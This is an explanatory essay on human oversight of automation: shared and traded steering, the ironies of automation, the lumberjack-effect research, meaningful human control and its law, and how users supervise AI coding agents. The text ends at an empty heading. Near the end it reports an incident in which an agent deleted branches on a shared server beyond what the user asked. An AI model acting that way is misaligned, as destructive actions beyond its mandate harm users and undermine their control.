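Shared control works badly when the software is confident and wrong. In the experiments in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), monkeys steered a robot with brain signals, and an obstacle appeared partway. In one failure, the monkey corrected its course late, but the software had already settled on the wrong target and overrode the correction. In another, the monkey didn't steer after passing the obstacle, so the software had nothing from which to infer the target.

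A cap on the machine's share limits the damage. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) sets the cap at 0.8 so that the person always has some influence. That may not be enough, because at a = 0.8 the vehicle in the example would turn to −2° and still hit the obstacle.

Designers can also reduce the machine's share when the two sides disagree, whatever the reason. The simplest version reacts to any human input. The walking robot in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) has a machine share of 0.3, which falls to 0.1 whenever the operator moves the joystick. In the example, a share of 0.1 would give +8.5°, a clear miss.

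*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the robot arm's share of control according to the angle between the person's command and the arm's own. The arm's share is almost 1 when the person pushes the same way, 0.5 when the person pushes at right angles, and almost 0 when the person pushes the opposite way. If the two tried to pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the person would get nearly full control. When the commands are at right angles, however, the arm still follows an even mixture of the two, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it could run into something. The person can then back the arm out by pushing directly against its motion.

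A third approach leaves the blending unchanged and checks the result. Guler and colleagues pass the blended command through a filter that looks for the closest movement that keeps a margin from every obstacle. In the example, such a filter would change +1° to +4°, and the vehicle would pass on the side the person chose. With a = 0.8, it would change −2° to −4°, and the vehicle would pass on the side the machine chose. The filter prevents the crash but doesn't settle whether the person or the machine should choose the route.

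Guler and colleagues tried this with ten people who controlled a simulated arm in virtual reality. Blending without the filter tended to cause more collisions than no blending, and adding the filter reduced them. Collisions were fewest with the filter and no blending. With ten participants these are only trends, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from the filter. Participants mostly preferred either plain manual control or blending with the filter.

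Designers could also let people choose how much control the machine has. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), users can change the machine's share at any point during the task. The joystick also sets the robot arm's speed, so the arm moves only while the user is pushing the joystick, except in the last stretch near the goal.

### The case for sharing the wheel

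Joost de Winter, Petermeijer and David Abbink debated sharing and trading control in front of their students for about ten years before they published their arguments in 2022. They limited the debate to cars and haptic shared control. De Winter began with six known pitfalls of automation, including lapses of attention, lost skills and misplaced trust.

Abbink blames these pitfalls on traded control rather than on automation itself. The same software can either steer the car alone or guide a driver who is also steering. A driver who has to keep steering stays in the loop, feels where the car is about to go, can correct the software without switching it off, and gets some practice at noticing its limits. Abbink argues that traded control works in airliners because pilots are selected and trained, work in pairs, and usually have more time to react than drivers do.

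In the experiment that best supports him, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers with haptic guidance stayed on the road, while all those who had left the steering to the car drove off it. In another simulator study, drivers with haptic guidance strayed less from their lane than either drivers without it or the same guidance with nobody holding the wheel. This is evidence that a driver and the guidance can do better together than either can alone.

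There is also some evidence from emergencies. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) reports an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and 21.2% when driving manually. That comparison doesn't include traded control, but a study on the expressways around Minneapolis does. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers there preferred a haptic accelerator to adaptive cruise control in dense traffic, and were annoyed at having to switch the cruise control off and on again.

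Abbink argues for shared control in cars that leave the driver responsible. Once a manufacturer is willing to take responsibility while its system is driving, he thinks traded control is best.

### The case for trading it

De Winter replies that haptic guidance gives small improvements on tasks that machines already do better than people. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane without guidance and 7.4 cm with it. On a wider road in another study, the distance fell from 23 cm to 14 or 16 cm, depending on the type of guidance. He says that if keeping to the centre were the goal, no human would be needed in the loop.

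He also thinks that sharing has several of the same pitfalls as trading:

- **Riskier driving.** On the narrow road, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. Reducing the torque at high speeds prevented this, and Abbink accepts that designers have to deal with it.
- **Lost skills.** Research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance doesn't help people learn and may hinder them. The long-term effect on drivers is unknown, and *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes an attempt to use haptic shared control for the opposite purpose, to teach race driving.
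- **Confusion.** When the driver and the software agree, the torque may be too weak to feel, so the driver can't tell by touch whether the system is on.
- **Conflict.** If the driver wants to overtake and the software's path stays in the lane, they push against each other. In a survey of drivers, lane-keeping assistance got lower trust ratings than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable.

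De Winter asks how often a sensor fails completely and without warning just before a bend, with a driver who has misunderstood the system. Investigators study such crashes, and engineers can then fix the causes.

His most striking numbers come from a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The automation was set either to avoid a pedestrian every time or to steer into oncoming traffic. De Winter supposes that it does the right thing in 99% of emergencies and the worst thing in 1%, and calculates the expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies:

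| Who steers | Expected collisions |
| --- | --- |
| The car alone | 10 |
| Both, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Both, with weak guidance | 228 |

The car alone crashes only in the ten cases where it does the worst thing. Drivers who share the wheel can prevent some of those crashes, but they cause many more by resisting when the car is right. De Winter calculates that the car alone would still do best even if it were right only 75% of the time.

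This is a good argument for letting a car steer by itself in an emergency. It is a weaker argument for letting it steer for an hour on the motorway, where the driver has time to stop paying attention. The calculation also starts from 1,000 real emergencies, so it leaves out any crashes the system might cause by swerving when there was no emergency. Since ordinary driving is far more common than emergencies, even a low rate of such errors could cause many crashes.

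Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act when people are too slow to. De Winter objects that excluding them protects the case for sharing control by removing a counterexample. Both have a point. Emergency braking shows that trading control can be safer, but it avoids most of the pitfalls of trading because the driver never hands over the task in advance.

### How much warning the driver gets

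Petermeijer, the referee, accuses both Abbink and de Winter of choosing convenient evidence. He says there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical contact keeps drivers mentally engaged, since a driver could hold the wheel and think about something else. He also rejects de Winter's argument that human error causes most accidents. He reasons that the law makes drivers responsible for the car, so they will be blamed for nearly every accident as long as the car works as designed.

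Petermeijer and others compared traded control with haptic shared control on a test track, using the same steering software for both. The car's path passed very close to a parked car. Drivers using traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Haptic shared control let them steer further away with the automation still on, but they had to push against it. Drivers preferred shared control, although Petermeijer thinks that either experience could annoy people enough to make them stop using the system.

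The three conclude that the choice between sharing and trading control depends on how complex the environment is. On a motorway, the automation can usually handle the situation or request help early, so trading works well. In moderately complex surroundings, the automation may fail without much notice, and a driver who is already steering can correct it sooner. In a crowded city centre, even sharing may stop working, and the person should drive. Their graph of this relationship is hypothetical, and they expect traded control to suit more environments as the technology improves.

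That seems right, but complexity matters mainly because it affects warning time. Traded control would work at a difficult junction if the car could recognise it a minute ahead and stop safely if nobody responded, but it would be dangerous on an empty road if the car could lose the lane without detecting it. Mercedes-Benz's first Level 3 system ran at up to 60 km/h on certain motorway sections, partly so that it could give drivers ten seconds' notice. The newer version reaches 95 km/h, so the range has grown as the three expected. De Winter and Abbink also disagreed less than the debate suggests. In the 2018 paper on shared control, which both co-wrote, they had already said that trading may be preferable when the person has enough time to get back into the loop.

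### Later side-by-side tests

Few experiments had directly compared sharing and trading control by 2022. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 24 drivers in a simulator. The car overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and in every automated trial its path led towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. Each driver had four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, any clear push on the wheel switched off the automatic steering until the driver eased off.

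When drivers shared control with the automation, they reacted sooner, kept more time between themselves and a collision, and needed less peak force. The difference was large for reaction time (1.33 standard deviations) but much smaller for time to collision (0.35). The reaction-time figure may overstate the advantage, because the researchers detected reactions differently in the two conditions. They found no clear difference in how much drivers and the automation pushed against each other.

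These results support Abbink's position, but the test conditions favoured it. Every trial included a silent failure, and the traded version gave no warnings or takeover requests. George and colleagues call their results preliminary and say neither version was state of the art.

Zhou and colleagues' robot study points the other way. Volunteers used a gamepad to help an arm with tasks such as stacking cups, and one of the arrangements was traded control: any input from the person switched the robot's own commands off until the person stopped. The success rates were:

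| Arrangement | Simulation | Real arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blend weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Traded control | 65.5% | 77.4% |

The equal blend did no better in simulation than the person alone. One of the simulated tasks required people to keep pushing against the robot's motion, and an equal blend can cancel much of that push. Traded control and the blend that gave way when the person opposed the robot both avoided this.

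Trading did well here even though the robot was very unreliable, which suggests that trading doesn't always need an environment the machine can handle. It probably worked because the volunteers watched the whole time with the gamepad in their hands and could take over at once, unlike a driver who has been reading.

Success rates also didn't determine which arrangement people preferred. Zhou and colleagues tested the system with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms. He finished faster with the robot's help and succeeded at least as often, but his first choice was still to control the arm entirely by himself.

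## What more automation does to the people who supervise it

The volunteers in Zhou and colleagues' study had good reason to keep watching the robot arm, which failed more than nine times in ten when it worked alone. Operators of more reliable machines have less reason to watch and many more hours to do it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, gave the classic account of what happens to such operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them.

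Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes a problem worse. She begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may well be the hardest. They also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

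### Why supervisors miss faults

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An operator who watches steady gauges through an eight-hour shift will therefore watch them badly for most of it. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down the readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

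Reliable automation also gives people a reason to relax. Slides from the US National Academies distinguish complacency, in which people stop monitoring the process, from automation bias, in which they follow the machine's advice without looking at the data behind it. A driver who looks at a phone while the car steers is complacent. A doctor who accepts a recommended dose without opening the kidney results shows automation bias, as does someone who approves an AI agent's fiftieth request without reading it. Both habits save effort on most days, because checking a machine that is nearly always right rarely turns up an error.

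Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tyre slowly loses air and begins to pull the motorway car to the left. The software gradually steers more to the right to keep the car in the middle of the lane. A driver who was steering would feel the pull, but one who is only watching may notice nothing until the software can't correct any further. Bainbridge's remedy is for the automation to monitor for unusual corrections and to fail obviously.

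Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to check the machine's decisions. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should settle a disagreement between them.

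When something does go wrong, a supervisor also knows less about the situation than someone who has been doing the work. People who control a plant by hand constantly predict what it will do and decide what to do next, and they remember those predictions and decisions better than the raw readings. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. A NASA presentation attributes part of the difficulty to the *generation effect*, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. A pilot who chose the last three headings is more likely to know where the aircraft is going than one who watched the autopilot choose them.

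### Rusty skills and uneven workload

When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, correct too much, and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how hard and when to act, so a veteran who has only monitored for several years may control the plant like a beginner. The swings also make faults harder to diagnose, because the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the last adjustment was too large.

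Knowledge also fades. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would never acquire those skills. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise general ways of solving problems. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get hardly any practice on the job.

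Operators may care about this as much as their employers do. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators would switch to manual control at night unless managers were present.

Automation often reduces operators' work when there is little to do and adds to it when there is already too much. The operator of an automated plant has almost nothing to do during a quiet shift, but if the automation fails, he or she has to find the fault, take unusual actions to contain it, and correct the effects of being out of practice at controlling the plant, all at once. Checking a computer's advice also takes effort. In one experiment that Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with the computer's help because they made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too.

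But automation can also help in an emergency. In another experiment, pilots dealing with an aircraft problem reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was on, presumably because they didn't have to fly by hand while they thought. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe likewise found that people in a complex control environment reported less workload as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. The effect depends heavily on whether the automation itself has failed or is still working while something else goes wrong.

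### The trade-off in 18 experiments

These mechanisms suggest that more automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

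The experiments used very different tasks and often didn't report the size of their effects, so the four researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, counting two conditions as tied if the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. With low, medium and high automation, for example, there are three pairs to compare. Tau is +1 if people do better with more automation in all three, and (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33, if they do better in two and worse in the third.

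The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages go in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but the results vary between experiments. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in only five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness got worse in five of the 11 that measured it, did not differ in four, and improved in two. The correlations describe how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. A tau of −1 could mean that people took two seconds or two minutes longer to recover.

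The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose or carry out an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The generation effect may explain this, because people who still choose the action have to think about the situation, and that thinking helps them when they have to take over.

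This boundary has been influential. It suggests that if a failure would be serious, designers should leave people at least some part in choosing what to do. The evidence is thin, though. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is an average of two numbers. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the main results.

Some designers try to avoid the trade-off by providing both kinds of automation. Researchers at the University of Western Australia tested this in 2025 with 192 people who looked for conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. A conflict means that two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other. The lower degree of automation highlighted conflicts and near misses, and participants had to resolve the conflicts themselves. The higher degree resolved the conflicts for them. The automation failed once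 for each participant:

| Automation provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher only | Higher | The baseline |
| Both | Higher only | 8 percentage points less |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Lower only | Lower | 42 points more |

When the highlighting still worked, people with both kinds also detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with only the higher kind. The highlighting was therefore a good backup, but only while it was reliable. People seem to have relied on it to decide where to look, so they often overlooked a conflict that it didn't mark.

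The last row doesn't fit the advice to keep people involved in choosing. The people who had to choose every action did worst, because they never noticed that they had a choice to make. Automation that only directs attention can cause serious trouble when it fails, and a designer who provides it as a backup should check that one faulty sensor can't disable both the backup and the main system.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

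Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the four that didn't and found little sign of the trade-off. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect of automation on any measure. In another, with military personnel who routed drones, more automation made routine performance worse.

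In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full control room simulator. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure that ran at four degrees of automation. Each time, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close another valve to stop the flow. Other problems followed, including an automatic reactor shutdown, and the stuck valve mattered again.

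The crews' situation awareness rose as the procedure became more automated, which is the opposite of the lumberjack effect. Automation had no significant effect on their workload or on how well they dealt with the failure.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the valve had broken but the computerised procedure had kept working. They argued that a working system that helps people manage faults could be expected to help more when it does more, so a proper test would have had the procedure suggest a wrong step or stop working.

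They also objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine and failure performance, and that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. They added that the test of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were, which is different from knowing whether a particular valve is open, and that operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

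The dispute resumed in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*) that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, usually as a sudden and unexplained loss of a function. In several aircraft accidents, the software worked as specified but received bad data. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, a faulty sensor reading triggered the flight control system. It hardly matters to the pilots whether the fault began in the sensor or in the software.

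Mica Endsley agreed that the stuck valve was a realistic automation failure, but she accepted most of the other objections. She added that the crews were probably no longer surprised after the first stuck valve, and that clear displays might have protected them. She also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, more than half of which included problems with situation awareness or being out of the loop.

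Skraaning and Jamieson answered that some crews had not found the solution, even after repeated exposure. They had also repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting the kind of effect they were looking for, and still found no effect on performance. They discounted the operators' complaints because these might have come from unfamiliarity with the new procedure.

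The experiment shows that more automation needn't make skilled crews worse at handling a fault in the plant, which is a large part of their job. As Wickens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show what happens when the procedure system itself gives bad advice. The accidents on Endsley's list prove that professionals can lose track of automated systems, but they can't show that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out flights where nothing went wrong. The lumberjack effect is therefore a reasonable warning to designers, but there isn't enough evidence to treat it as a general law about complex workplaces.

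### When more automation is worth the risk

Even if failures become more costly, more automation can still be the better choice if they are rare enough. Suppose a factory can run a process with low or high automation, with these invented costs:

| | Routine run | Run with a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low automation | 10 | 500 |
| High automation | 6 | 1,000 |

If p is the share of runs in which the automation fails, the average cost of a run is:

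cost = (1 − p) × routine cost + p × failure cost

High automation costs 4 less than low automation on each routine run and 500 more on each failure. Their expected costs are equal when 4 × (1 − p) = 500 × p, where p is the failure rate, which gives p = 4/504, or about 0.8%. High automation is cheaper if 0.5% of runs fail (10.97 per run against 12.45), but low automation is cheaper if 1% fail (14.90 against 15.94).

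The factory may struggle to find out whether its failure rate is below 0.8%. If runs are independent, it would need about 370 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. A few good months may not be enough, and the acceptable rate for something like an aircraft or a reactor would be far lower.

The calculation also treats the cost of a failure as fixed, while Bainbridge's argument implies that it can rise as failures become rarer. Suppose engineers halve the failure rate of the highly automated process from 1% to 0.5%, but operators get half as much practice as a result and each failure costs 2,000 instead of 1,000. The average cost is then 15.97 per run, almost exactly what it was before. Low automation with the same failure rate would cost 12.45, so high automation would be more expensive even though its failure rate was below the 0.8% line. The factory could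 spend some of its savings on simulator training to prevent this.

High and low automation may also fail at different rates. If low automation failed in 1% of runs, high automation would lead to smaller losses on average as long as it failed in less than about 0.9%. The 18 experiments only show which condition did better, so they can't be used to estimate the losses in a real decision of this kind.

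### People without training

Most drivers of partly automated cars get no special training, unlike nuclear operators and airline pilots, who receive both initial and ongoing training. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) draws on experience with pilots to propose minimum training standards for these drivers. One lesson from aviation was that working with automation sometimes made it harder for pilots to pay attention and manage distractions, some of which the automation introduced.

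Drivers seem to have similar trouble. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared manual driving with supervised driving at SAE Level 2. The differences, in standard deviations, were:

| Measure | Difference at Level 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Mental workload | No significant difference (0.04) |
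| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | 0.51 more |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone | 0.28 more |

On average, therefore, supervising the car was about as demanding as driving it, which doesn't fit the idea that automation leaves people with nothing to do. But new supervisors may have to work harder than experienced ones. In one of the studies, only drivers who had used Level 2 automation before reported a lower workload than in manual driving. If that pattern holds generally, a short test with new users would miss some of the complacency that develops later.

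The result for looking away is the most convincing of the three. It was similar on real roads and in simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias. The result for other activities is weaker. It came mainly from three groups of drivers in simulators, where the difference was 0.76. The on-road studies showed no significant difference, and there was evidence of publication bias.

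Looking away more doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, since a quick glance at the scenery is usually harmless. Vasta and Biondi mention US guidelines that treat a task as distracting if it requires single glances of more than two seconds and more than 12 seconds in total. A difference in standard deviations doesn't measure how often drivers exceeded those limits. In almost all the on-road studies, an experimenter rode in the car, which may have made drivers behave better than they would alone.

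These findings are harder to extend to the general public's use of AI. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that generative AI can automate all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to producing the result, and that people use it for almost any subject. They say researchers established findings like the lumberjack effect only in trained operators who worked in limited domains. They consider it an open question whether such effects persist, grow or change in this new setting.

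The gap in training is smaller than this suggests, because most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had practised a task for a short time. The difference in tasks matters more. In those experiments, the automation failed at a clear moment, and people could usually discover that it had. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement may get a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, and may never find out.

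Overreliance probably carries over best, because it requires only a machine that is usually right and a person who would rather not check. Loss of skill is harder to predict. A lawyer who stops reading contracts may get worse at it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, but a tenant who could never read one has no such skill to lose and may be better off with an AI that is sometimes wrong than with no help. Students are more like the second generation of plant operators, who started out with the automation already in place. If they use AI for every essay, they may never learn enough about writing to notice when the AI writes badly.

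## When a person in the loop has real control

The operators in Bainbridge's automated plants had *nominal* control of the computers, which means that the rules allowed them to approve, change or stop what the computers did. But they often couldn't check the computers' decisions. Control is *effective* if the person would usually notice a bad decision and prevent it.

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly defines human oversight as meaningful, rather than a procedural formality, when active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out meaningful oversight of a machine that happened to make no mistakes, because nobody could improve its decisions. A better test is what the person would do if the machine made a mistake.

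### Five things the person needs

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) argues that a person needs more than an override button to have control. They need relevant information, enough time, an understanding of how the system can fail, a technical means of intervening, and an organisation that permits them to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that the person must want to do the job well and work somewhere that rewards it. Effective control also requires a willingness to refuse.

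Suppose a city uses software to find people who shouldn't be receiving housing benefit. The software recommends stopping one woman's payments because it has confused her with a better-paid woman of the same name. An official has to review the recommendation before the payments stop. In each version of the case below, the official lacks one of the five things and has the other four:

| Missing | What happens |
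| --- | --- |
| Information | The screen shows the woman's name and a risk score, but not the salary record behind the score. The official can't see that the record belongs to someone else. |
| Time | The whole file is on the screen, but the official has 200 cases to review that day, or about two minutes each. Reading this file properly takes 20. |
| Competence | The official started last week and doesn't know that a matching name and birth year aren't enough to identify someone. |
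| Authority | The official finds the mistake and objects. The software saves the objection as a comment and stops the payments anyway. |
| Willingness to refuse | The official finds the mistake and could reject the recommendation. But managers question every rejection and never question an approval, so the official approves. |

The woman loses her benefit in all five versions. Except where the official lacks authority, the city's records show the same approval they would show after a careful review of a correct recommendation. An auditor who only counted approvals couldn't tell whether the officials were useful.

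The remedies also differ. A training course would help the new official but not the one with 200 cases a day. Better software could supply the salary record, but only the employer can stop managers from punishing rejections. Fixing one problem can also make another worse, because an official who gets more information needs more time to read it.

### From weapons to philosophy

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on weapons that could choose and attack targets themselves.

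The phrase was useful to diplomats because supporters and critics of such weapons could both accept it, but it helped less in deciding which weapons to allow. A soldier who presses a button whenever a computer displays a target is in the loop, but few people would say the soldier controls the choice of target. States still have not agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous.

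The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This means that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, someone driving to work has guidance control if they would turn back on hearing that their house was on fire. Someone acting under hypnosis doesn't, because the process belongs to the hypnotist.

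Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the two parts to machines:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace that behaviour back to at least one person who understands the system and his or her own responsibility for what it does.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. The F-16's ground-collision system takes over without the pilot's approval, but it could still be under meaningful human control. It responds to the pilot's reason for not hitting the ground and, by waiting until the last instant, to the pilot's reasons for flying low. Its behaviour can be traced to the engineers who specified it in advance. The benefits software has an official in the loop but could still fail both conditions. It stops the payments without good reason, and its engineers may not know benefits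 law, while the officials may not know how it matches records.

This is the account's main advantage over counting the people in the loop. The account's main difficulty is deciding whose reasons matter. A car that always keeps to the speed limit responds to the lawmakers' reasons but not to those of a driver who is late. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions allow for both sets of reasons but don't rank them, so two people could accept the account and still disagree about the car. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a theory engineers can apply directly.

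### Measuring it in a car

Later researchers turned the two conditions into four properties for engineers to aim for. The system should stay within a domain where its use is morally acceptable. The person and the system should have compatible representations of the situation and of each other. The person should have the ability and authority to control the outcome, and someone should know they are responsible for it.

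George and colleagues tried to measure the last three in the simulator experiment that compared shared and traded steering. After each automated trip, the 24 drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, such as that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control.

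They confirmed only one of the 15. The more drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. The car was following a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, so, as George and colleagues point out, a car can make drivers feel understood without adapting to them at all.

Drivers who reacted more slowly to the car's failure tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what was predicted. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. The result could also be due to chance, because testing 15 links at once requires a stricter significance threshold of about p = 0.003, and this link doesn't meet it (p = 0.014). The link between pushing and feeling understood does meet the threshold (p = 0.001).

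Even if the second finding is a fluke, the experiment gives no reason to treat a feeling of control as a measure of control. A manufacturer could probably improve its ratings by making the steering softer, without making the car any better at avoiding motorcyclists. A better test would give the driver a reason to act differently, such as an obstacle in the lane, and check whether the car's path changed.

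### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues and Crick both summarise its main demands. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's limitations and watch for anomalies;
- interpret its outputs;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene or stop the system.

These demands cover information, some aspects of competence, and the technical side of authority. None of them guarantees overseers enough time or protects those who refuse. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general set out what overseers should do but give little attention to whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

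As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

In a report on AI published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that having a human in the loop doesn't by itself amount to meaningful human involvement (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). As Crick describes the argument, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. An official who first sees a risk score and then looks for reasons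 to agree with it would fail this test.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, a new AI law and a single independent regulator. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee also objects that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The government had two months to answer these recommendations, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

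Some legal scholars doubt that requiring human oversight is a good idea. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that the policies often assume abilities people don't have. Such a law can make a flawed system look safe enough to use. This objection is strong against rules that only require someone to be present, but weaker against rules that require evidence of what the person catches. Neither Article 14's list nor the committee's statement requires such evidence.

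### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents make the problem harder because they act quickly and often. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can also let it run without asking and interrupt it when they want to.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined what users actually do. Those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

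Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Users thus move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and the rise in interruptions suggests that at least some of them are still watching.

That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users have effective control. An agent that never stops to ask gives its user more opportunities to interrupt, so interruptions might rise even if users paid no more attention than before. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the study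 doesn't report how many harmful actions users missed.

Data from other companies' software built on Anthropic's models raises a further concern. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people check least where they would have the most to check. (An AI model made these classifications, and it couldn't see any human review that happened later.)

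The agent can help by deciding when to involve the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. An agent can only do this when it recognises that it is unsure. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server without asking whether the user meant only the local copies.

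### Approval fatigue

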